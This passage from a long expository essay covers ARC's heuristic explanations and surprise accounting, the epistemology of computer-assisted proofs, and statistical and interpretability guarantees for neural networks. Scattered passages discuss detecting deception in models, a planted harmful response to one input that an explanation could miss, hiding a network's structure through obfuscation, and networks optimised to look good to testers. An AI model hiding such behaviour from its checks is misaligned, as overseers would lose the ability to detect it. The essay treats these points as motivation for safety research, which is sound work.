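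Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful replacement may still be incomplete, because it may lack a feature for something the model represents. A small δ limits how much the missing feature can contribute at that layer, but later layers can amplify the contribution. If a missing feature changes layer 2 by 0.01 and each of the next ten layers doubles the difference, it changes the output by about 10. A replacement can therefore meet a tolerance that looks strict at one layer and still omit something that determines what the model does.

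## Explanations that a later finding can overturn

A proof has to allow for the worst that any unexamined part of a network could do. ARC is working on explanations that instead assume parts of a network are unrelated unless a connection between them is known. A computer would find such an explanation, and another program would use it to predict the network's behaviour, so no person would need to read it. But the prediction would only be a best estimate, and anyone who discovered a connection could overturn it.

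### Proving that nothing is there

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that provable guarantees will not work for large networks, because such guarantees need worst-case bounds even on interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

In ARC's example, one neuron in an image-recognition network detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron that also detects curves. Researchers conclude from the weights between the two that the first drives the second. To prove this, they would also have to show that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the signal. Nobody has seen such a neuron, and most researchers would think it reasonable to assume none exists.

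Proving that something has no structure is generally hard. About a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros, and the natural explanation is that nothing about π favours one digit over another. But as of March 2026, nobody had proved that all ten digits appear equally often in the long run, as Thimons (2026) noted in *Tidy Tuesday* when testing the first million digits. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that could upset the balance, including patterns nobody has thought of.

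This argument is a little weaker than it was in 2024. AI systems have since proved some new theorems, and one of them may settle the question about π. Still, mathematicians need to prove a theorem about π only once, whereas every newly trained network would need its own proof.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, a formal best estimate that assumes no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the default assumption behind it. If you can estimate the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how the events are related, treat them as independent:

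> P(*A* and *B*) ≈ P(*A*) × P(*B*)

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If *x* being prime made *x* + 2 no more or less likely to be prime, about one number in 191 would begin a twin pair, or roughly 5,200 pairs below a million.

The true count is 8,169. The estimate is too low partly because it leaves out a connection between *x* and *x* + 2. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on partly offsets this, and together these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Smaller numbers are also prime more often than numbers near a million. Allowing for that as well gives about 8,250, within 1% of the true count.

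Every step in this reasoning is ordinary deduction except the presumption of independence. The reasoning also works where counting is impossible. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. No computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits to see whether any produces an output of all zeros. But if each has an independent 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%.

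ARC has tried the method on the networks that pick out the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the result is much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proof's bound is.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

To compare explanations, ARC measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation. The unit is the bit. An event with a probability of 1 in 2*ᵏ* carries *k* bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin carry ten bits. An explanation also costs bits, one for each yes-or-no coincidence that it relies on. *Surprise accounting* adds the two:

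> total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half combines them in pairs using four gates, then two, then one. Each of these gates is an AND or an OR, and NOT gates reverse some of the signals. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs but different gates, and one last gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

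With no explanation, this is like 256 coin flips that all come up heads, so the surprise is 256 bits.

It helps to notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE. If the halves behave like independent coin flips, the gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Noticing this takes one bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

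The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the eight inputs has a NOT gate where it enters one half of the circuit but not where it enters the other. At each of the seven later positions, either both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. The signals entering the first layer of gates are therefore exact opposites in the two halves. If one half then has an AND where the other has an OR, the results are still opposite. If both gates are the same but we don't know which kind they are, the results are uncorrelated. With no known pattern in the gates, they are equally likely to match or differ, so the correlation halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.78125. The explanation now takes 16 bits and leaves 91.17, for a total of 107.17.

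Finally, every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. This adds seven coincidences and removes all the remaining surprise. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not (*p* and *q*)" means the same as "(not *p*) or (not *q*)", so the bottom half always computes the negation of the top half. One of the two halves must therefore be TRUE, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half is.

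| What someone has noticed | Estimated chance of TRUE | Cost of explanation | Surprise left | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 0.75 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 0.78125 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of ANDs and ORs | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the explanation in the last row is a proof, and the earlier ones lead to wrong conclusions. Someone who knew only that the last gate was an OR would expect about 64 of the 256 inputs to give FALSE. The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total, because it adds 15 bits and removes only slightly more. A search that kept only large improvements would discard this pattern and might never reach the explanation that needs 23 bits.

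### More information can reverse the answer

A heuristic explanation is *defeasible*, which means that its conclusion can be revised when someone points out more structure, whereas adding a premise never invalidates a proof.

The revision can be drastic. If you apply the presumption of independence to *x* and *x* + 1, you again get about 5,200 pairs below a million in which both numbers are prime, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculation contained no mistake, but it allowed only for chance and not for an overlooked connection between the two numbers.

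Christiano and colleagues build this difference into their definitions. A proof checker checks a single proof and may return no verdict, but a *heuristic estimator* takes a statement and a set of arguments and always returns a number. It needs a set because no single argument settles the matter. If Alice finds a reason to believe the statement and Bob finds a reason to doubt it, the estimator has to weigh both.

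A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that *A* is +1, which raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the estimate has moved away from it.

A dishonest person could exploit this. If half of 100 such numbers are +1 and half are −1, someone could raise the estimate of their sum from 0 to 30 by proving that 30 of them are +1 and saying nothing about the others. Each proof would be valid, but the true sum would still be 0. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but a heuristic estimator's output depends on which true facts someone chose to submit.

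### What could do the kernel's job?

To replace the kernel, ARC would first need an exact rule for turning arguments into estimates. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate.

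Even a simple rule can fail these tests, such as proving the best upper and lower limits you can and then guessing the midpoint. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The rule then gives ½ for each of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, but the true sum is 1, because exactly one of the four products is 1 and the rest are 0. A more sophisticated rule that Christiano and colleagues devised for circuits often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

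A score such as total surprise could at least show which of two explanations is better, and might also show when to stop searching. The person who built ARC's circuit chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been free: seven gates, fifteen places for a NOT gate, and the last gate. The best explanation also has a total surprise of 23 bits. ARC suggests that when the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing a phenomenon, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

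For a trained network, someone would first have to measure that optimisation in bits, which is much harder than counting the gates in a circuit they built. An explanation could also get a good total while omitting the detail that matters most. Suppose a network has 2³⁰ possible inputs, about a billion, and somebody has planted a harmful response to one of them. An explanation that names that input takes 30 bits to do so. One that treats the harmful response as a one-in-a-billion accident leaves about 31 bits of surprise. The two explanations score almost equally, but only the first identifies the dangerous input.

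A closer counterpart to the kernel would be a program that checks explanations. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) conjecture that a fast program of this kind exists for a certain property of networks. The program would accept any network with the property if given the right, reasonably short piece of advice, but would reject 99% of random networks whatever the advice. Acceptance would therefore be evidence that a network is unusual, but would not prove that it has the property. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

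ARC's more recent answer is that nothing needs to check the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of finding an estimator that satisfies the *matching sampling principle*. Given a network's weights and a suitable explanation, the estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. The explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, but it can't just contain the answer, because the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

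The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition, but the main idea is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Michael Winer gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score up to 2³⁰. If 60 of 100 sampled numbers score +1, ordinary sampling gives an average of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from an average of 0 and treats the scores as unrelated. The 100 known scores add 20 to the total, so its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

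Winer noted that nobody had proved the scores were unrelated, but that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies something weaker than independence, which is that the total of the scores grows only slightly faster than the square root of their number, much as it would for coin flips. This is enough to show that the average is close to 0, and Alpöge's proof has since made that part of the heuristic argument a theorem.

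ARC avoids sampling because training optimises a network to look good to the people who test it. It proposes instead to build the explanation during training, with an algorithm that records each new structure as it forms. This procedure would be guaranteed to give accurate estimates on average over many training runs, without a separate check of each explanation. Some true explanations would take very long to check anyway. For example, a training procedure might try many random networks and keep the one with the highest average output. The explaining algorithm has a record of this selection, so it can state that the network's average is unusually high for a random network, but it can't prove this briefly. Verifying such statements would multiply an estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC considers impractical.

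Another reason to watch the training is that someone could hide a network's structure from even a thorough search of the weights. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from the finished code except which outputs it gives for which inputs, and someone could hide the structure of a network in the same way.

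Dozens of volunteers could recheck Alpöge's proof using only the files he had released. Someone who received only a network and its explanation could not check the explanation this way, because confidence in it would depend on how both were produced. They would have to trust the record of the training or repeat the training themselves.

### Estimating an average without samples

ARC's clearest success so far came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random and estimated each individual network's average output over random inputs.

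The usual method runs the network many times and averages the results. If each layer has *n* units, one run takes about *n*² operations, and an error of about ε requires about 1/ε² runs. The total number of operations is therefore proportional to *n*²/ε². The new method achieves the same accuracy with a number of operations proportional to *n*/ε², so it is about *n* times faster in sufficiently wide networks.

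It does this without running any inputs through the network. Suppose a unit computes max(0, *z*), where *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average to within about 0.01 would take around 3,400 samples, but the formula gives it immediately. Wu and colleagues apply similar formulas layer by layer. They track *cumulants*, summary statistics that start with each unit's average, then describe how pairs of units vary together, then groups of three, and so on. Above a chosen order *K*, they mostly treat the cumulants as zero. This is a version of the presumption of independence, because it ignores more complicated relationships between the units.

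The proof of the speed-up has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the layers become wider.
- Each unit applies a polynomial to its input, which excludes max(0, *z*).
- The target error is small, with ε² at most of order 1/*n*².

Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend beyond polynomials, and their experiments mainly used max(0, *z*). In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the advantage in running time is smaller because the current software also spends a lot of time on other steps.

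The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such outputs. People who worry about rare but catastrophic behaviour need such estimates.

But random networks are the most favourable case for the default assumption. They are untrained, so there is no learned structure to point out, and the explanation that accompanies the estimate is empty. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. They describe trained networks as a key challenge and expect a solution to require access to the training process.

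In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. He added that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

### Can anyone find the explanations?

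Much of the published criticism comes from inside the programme. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, described the obstacles in a series of posts that ARC publicised on its website. His greatest concern was *empirical regularities*, facts that a network has absorbed from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which no calculation inside the network explains. An explanation has to take some such facts as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

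He also worried that an algorithm that rewarded deeper explanations could explain too much. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. The algorithm could then use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's behaviour, before it reached anything dangerous.

Matolcsi was also unsure that every striking regularity has a short explanation. His example was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic argument for it.

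ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer planned to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that helps to answer typical questions, although a very specific question might need some extra advice. Facts about a purely computational system, such as how much losing a queen hurts a chess program, would no longer count as empirical regularities, and the estimator would have to derive them. The estimator could take only facts about the outside data as given, and simpler facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", would be preferred. "This model always behaves well" would not qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

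This is a better place to draw the line, but ARC acknowledges that it makes the task larger. The explanation now has to cover all the structure the network has learned, and ARC has postponed most of the work on real data until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. It is also even less plausible that people could read the explanation, which would be nearly six times as long as the one Christiano once hoped would be enough for GPT-3.

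In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned that year as executive director, describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

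## Whether an account of a trained network is mathematics or an empirical claim

Someone can overturn one of ARC's estimates by deducing a new fact from a network's weights, without observing anything in the world. But most accounts of real networks depend on experiments such as ablation, which makes them look more like theories in physics than theorems. Tymoczko argued in 1979, however, that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem also contains an experiment.

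### An experiment inside a proof

In a traditional proof, a reader can follow the reasoning from the premises to the conclusion. The four-colour proof relies on a computer's report to fill a gap, the step showing that every configuration on the list is reducible. To accept the report, the reader must believe that the machine worked and that the program did what its programmers intended. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument, those beliefs rest on experience with computers. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem mathematicians knew *a posteriori*, or partly from experience, instead of *a priori*, by reasoning alone.

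He thought that this threatened four common beliefs:

- People know all mathematical theorems a priori.
- Mathematics has no empirical content.
- Mathematics relies on proofs and never on experiments.
- Theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

The belief about content seems safer than the others, because a change in how people know a theorem need not change what it is about. If the computer had broken down in 1976, Appel and Haken would have had no proof, but four colours would still have been enough for every map.

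Thomas (2004), in *Welcome to the maths lab*, reported that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had decided to regard the computer parts of proofs as essentially uncheckable and similar to scientific experiments, a view like Tymoczko's.

### Is all calculation empirical?

Teller replied that only the checking was new, and that the proof was a proof in the old sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that the four-colour proof does rest partly on empirical beliefs, but that this was not new. Suppose you multiply 347 by 28 on paper and get 9,716. To trust the answer, you have to believe that you made no slips and that the last line really is 9,716, and both are beliefs about marks on paper. On this view, mathematics has been partly empirical for as long as people have relied on written calculations.

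The logician Dag Prawitz accepted that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but he didn't think this made it doubtful. He pointed out that a computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at UCLA, argued in 1998 that knowledge gained from a computer could be a priori. He compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may use a lemma they remember proving yesterday. They infer the lemma from the reasoning they remember, not from a fact about their brain, and they don't first test whether their memory is reliable. Burge thought that people are entitled to rely on memory this way unless they have a reason to doubt it, whereas trusting a thermometer takes more than reasoning.

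In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey defend Burge's view of the four-colour proof. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was working on and how. Duede and Davey call such a program *mathematically transparent*. Burge contrasted the program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Even an excellent track record would give other people only the kind of evidence for the genius's claims that they have for a weather forecast.

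A neural network is like the genius. Duede and Davey imagine one trained to recognise whether a graph, a set of dots joined by lines, is four-colourable, meaning that four colours are enough to give joined dots different colours. The network made no mistakes in testing and now classifies a new batch of graphs as four-colourable. That claim is pure mathematics, but the evidence for it is the network's track record, because nobody knows what procedure it followed. If the network also produced a formal proof, people could run a transparent proof checker on it and know the result a priori, even if they understood neither the network nor the proof.

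Burge later withdrew a closely related claim, that people can sometimes learn things a priori from what others tell them. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge thought such knowledge was always empirical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his reason was that a person first has to perceive the words, so perception always provides part of the support. The same seems to apply to someone who reads a computer's result on a screen.

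The philosopher Kai-Yee Wong would reply that experience only gives people *access* to an a priori justification. You need your eyes to read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but your eyesight is not one of its premises. A reader who has understood the proof can go through it again with their eyes shut. Wong's reply is less convincing for a 17-million-line proof, because someone who stopped trusting the screen that displayed "accepted" would have no reasoning of their own to rely on.

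So Tymoczko seems to have been right that people know some theorems partly from experience, though Detlefsen and Luker were right that this was less new than he supposed. An account of a network is therefore not unlike an accepted proof merely because people support it with empirical evidence. But the evidence concerns different things in the two cases. With a proof, the empirical doubt is about whether a machine followed a procedure correctly, and the kernel bugs of 2026 show that this doubt is reasonable. The doubt is never about how maps or primes happen to behave in the places someone looked.

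### A trained network as a mathematical object

Once its weights are fixed, a network is a mathematical function, and many claims about it are true or false as mathematics. The output of the toy network, *a* + *b* + 0.1*c*, is never negative, because none of *a*, *b* and *c* can be negative. No experiment could overturn this. The claim that a particular circuit's scores differ from GPT-3's by at most 0.1 on every input of ten pieces of text is likewise mathematical, as is the claim that every map needs only four colours. It is true or false even if nobody ever finds out which.

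Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason. It studies formal objects with the methods of a natural science. Researchers observe, form conjectures and try to refute them. Unlike physicists, who use mathematics to describe what they observe, they are observing something that is already mathematical. They know every weight, can repeat an experiment exactly, and can alter any part of the network as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist being able to see and move every atom. But researchers still have to propose features and test for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

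It may help to separate running a network from generalising about it. In 1992 the philosopher Shelley Stillwell, drawing on Wittgenstein, listed several contrasts between proofs and experiments. One is that a repeated proof must give the same result, or it was not the same proof, whereas a repeated experiment may turn out differently. By this test, running a fixed network on one input is a calculation. If two runs on that input disagree, one of them contains an error. Generalising from tested inputs to untested ones is the experimental part.

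Mathematicians sometimes take that step too, and it can mislead them. The +1 and −1 scores in Winer's example depend on a number's prime factors. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that their running total is never above zero from 2 onwards. This first fails at 906,150,257, so anyone who had tested the first 900 million cases would have had strong evidence for a false claim.

A researcher who tests an account on a million inputs is in a similar position. The claim may be mathematical, and somebody might one day prove it, but for now the support for it is empirical.

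### What remains empirical

People who rely on an account of a trained network usually care about a machine in use, and a theorem about a function does not answer every question about that machine.

| What someone might prove | What they would still have to find out |
|---|---|
| The toy network is within 0.5 of the true distance on 94 of the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9 | Whether users enter those pairs equally often |
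| A latent labelled "deception" stays below 0.1 on every input in a set *S* | Whether the latent tracks deception |
| The function outputs 5.1 for the inputs 8 and 3 | Whether the chip computes that function |
| An account matches the network with these weights | Whether the network in use still has these weights |

A proved accuracy bound always applies to a stated distribution of inputs, and no theorem can establish that the network's actual inputs will follow that distribution. For instance, the toy network's accuracy drops from 94% to 33% if users enter only the numbers 7, 8 and 9.

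A language model's inputs depend on more than its users. When a model searches the web, for instance, its next input depends on what strangers have written there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the system around it, which may include search tools, hidden instructions and other models. They warn that mechanistic accounts, which cover only the model, may explain little about how a complicated system behaves.

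Whether a label fits also depends partly on the world. Even if people agreed on a definition of deception, they would have to compare the latent with actual cases. Suppose a model tells a customer that their refund went out yesterday. The weights don't show whether this is false, which depends on the bank's records, or whether the customer believes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can agree on all the data and statistics but still disagree about what a measurement means, because they hold different theories about the thing it is supposed to measure.

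### Rounding, hardware and new weights

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description of perfectly repeatable experiments fits the ideal function better than it fits the machine that runs it. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

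The chips that run language models add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests they are handling. The same input can therefore produce slightly different scores for candidate words on different runs. If two words are almost tied, the model may choose a different one, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

Much of this could go into the theorem. It could specify the rounding and the order of operations, which would define a slightly different but still exact function, or it could cover every possible order. It could not establish that a particular chip is free of defects. Checking a proof by computer also assumes that the hardware works, but people can run the kernel again on another machine and compare the results. Repetition helps less when a network controls a valve, because a fault may open the valve before anyone can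 repeat the calculation.

Further training is a bigger problem, since it changes the function itself. Suppose it changes the toy network's output from *a* + *b* + 0.1*c* to *a* + *b* + 0.101*c*. For the four pairs of numbers that add up to 15, the old network was off by exactly 0.5, the largest error allowed. The new one is off by 0.505, so its accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. An account of the old network is now wrong about the new one, although only one weight has changed, by 1%.

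Retraining a network does not make a theorem about the old network false, but the theorem is then about a function that nobody is using any more. The Riemann hypothesis does not have this problem, because the primes do not change.

A company can tell exactly when this has happened by comparing the file of weights in use with the file that researchers studied, much as Sutherland checked his copy of Mathlib. It is harder to tell how much of the account still holds. Some updates may leave most of the mechanism unchanged, and a proved limit on how far the outputs have moved might preserve a guarantee that had some slack, though the toy network had none on those four pairs.

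A guarantee is easier to extend to a new network if it came from a general method. Gross and colleagues' programs can calculate a new accuracy bound from any set of weights for the same architecture. No such program exists for a label that people supported by looking at examples, so they have to test the label again on the new network. It may fail, since Wu and colleagues' account of shuffling did not fit 45 of their 100 near-perfect networks.

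### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Since most claims about large networks rest on samples, it matters how much a sample can establish. Suppose a team draws 10,000 requests independently from the mix it expects in use, and the network handles all of them correctly. If the network's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a record this clean is:

> (1 − *p*)^10,000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. Any network with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03%.

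The true rate may be zero. But the test can't distinguish zero from 0.03%, and at 0.03% a network that people use a billion times will fail about 300,000 times. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that *n* trials without a failure give a limit of about 3/*n*:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
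| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Three billion trials may be feasible if a program can recognise a failure, as it can when a network does arithmetic, but even 10,000 is a lot if a lawyer has to read every answer.

Nobody would accept a long proof on this sort of evidence. If someone picked 10,000 of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof at random and found them all correct, they could conclude only that at most about 5,000 lines were wrong, and one wrong line might be enough to invalidate the proof.

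The calculation also assumes that requests after release come from the same mix as the tests. Suppose the network always fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the test mix. A sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the network will probably pass. If this kind makes up 1 in 100 requests after release, a billion uses will produce 10 million failures, over 30 times the supposed limit. A malicious user who discovers the weakness can send only requests of this kind.

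This is a good reason to want an account of the mechanism as well as a test record. People who know how the network fails may be able to identify the dangerous requests before anyone sends one. But an account that nobody has read can have the same weakness as the network. If the only evidence for it is that its predictions matched the network's behaviour on 10,000 sampled inputs, it could still be wrong on 0.03% of such inputs, and on a much larger share of other kinds of input.

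### Statistical guarantees for labels

The same kind of reasoning can give guarantees about what a single neuron responds to. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) studies methods that pick, from a list of candidates, the concept that best matches a neuron's activity on a collection of images. One way to score a match is accuracy, the share of images for which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent.

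The worry is that a concept might win by luck. With *n* images and *N* candidate concepts, Yan and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, every concept's measured accuracy is within this distance of its true accuracy:

> √(ln(2*N*/0.05) / 2*n*)

For 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, this distance is 2.3 percentage points. The winner could have scored 2.3 points too high and the best concept 2.3 points too low, so the winner's true accuracy is at most 4.6 points below that of the best concept on the list. With a million concepts, the distance rises only to 3.0 points.

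The theorem assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that images are drawn independently from one distribution. Yan and colleagues consider these assumptions mild. The theorem also depends on being able to tell whether a concept is present in an image. In practice, a human annotator or another AI model decides this, so strictly speaking, the guarantee is about agreement with that human or model.

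A bigger difficulty is that a bad label can have high accuracy. One of Yan and colleagues' simulated neurons is active on 5% of images, and the concept used as its label appears in 0.1%. The label's accuracy is 95.08%, even though more than 98% of the images that activate the neuron don't contain the concept. A label that never applied to any image would score 95%.

Other scores are more informative but need more data when a concept is rare. *Recall* is how often the neuron is active on images that contain the concept. About ten of 10,000 images would contain this concept, and with ten examples the guarantee for recall is plus or minus 43 percentage points, even for a single concept chosen in advance. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 738 examples, and therefore around 738,000 images. Yan and colleagues suggest that users facing a rare concept could switch to a score that converges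 faster. Accuracy converges fastest in their simulations, but it is less useful than recall here, even though its guarantee would be tighter. Anyone looking for signs of deception in a model that rarely deceives people would also have to choose between a more useful score and a tighter guarantee.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to measure how stable a label is. They draw 100 new collections at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method on each. They then list the resulting labels, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. When they tried this on a network that recognises photographs, one labelling method gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while another gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

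Their formula for the probability that the resulting set contains the right concept assumes that this concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If the original collection is unrepresentative, every run will have the same problem. The procedure therefore seems better suited to measuring how much a label depends on the choice of images than to establishing that the label is right.

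In one of their examples, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays might have a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that responds instead to markings a particular hospital puts on its images. If that hospital treats most of the serious cases and nobody included "hospital markings" on the list of concepts, "lung opacity" could be chosen in all 100 runs. Further resampling would not expose the mistake, but testing the neuron on X-rays from a hospital with different markings might.

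## Whether independent checks agree

It is reasonable to trust the Riemann proof largely because independently written kernels agree on it. Researchers can try something similar with a neural network by giving it to several analysts with different tools and checking whether their accounts match.

Different proofs of the same theorem can all be correct. The proofs of the four-colour theorem use different lists of configurations, and each list is enough to establish the theorem. But when the claim is that a network works by certain steps, two explanations that give different steps conflict, and at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

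### Two circuits in one small network

"Exclusive or", or XOR, is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Here is a network that computes it for inputs *x* and *y* that are each 0 or 1:

- *a* = max(0, *x* − *y*)
- *b* = max(0, *y* − *x*)
- *p* = max(0, *x* + *y*)
- *q* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

The output is (*a* + *b* + *p* − 2*q*)/2, and anything above ¼ counts as TRUE.

Suppose one analyst removes *p* and *q*. The remaining circuit still gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, so she concludes that the network detects when one input is present without the other. A second analyst removes *a* and *b*, finds that *p* and *q* also give the right answer every time, and concludes that the network detects when at least one input is present and cancels the result if both are. The two circuits share no units and use different algorithms. Both analysts are right that their circuit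 is enough, but either would be wrong to add that this is how the network computes XOR, because the full network runs both algorithms and averages the results.

Trained networks can contain far more rival explanations than this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit separately, and 85 made no errors. For each of these circuits, they then listed the ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, while staying consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

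They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had the effect expected from the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one reading either.

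These networks had a trivial task and plenty of spare capacity, which may have made competing explanations unusually common. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Would two analysts agree about GPT-2?

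Researchers who study circuits in language models often use sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The model should continue with "Anna". A random guess between the two names would be right half the time.

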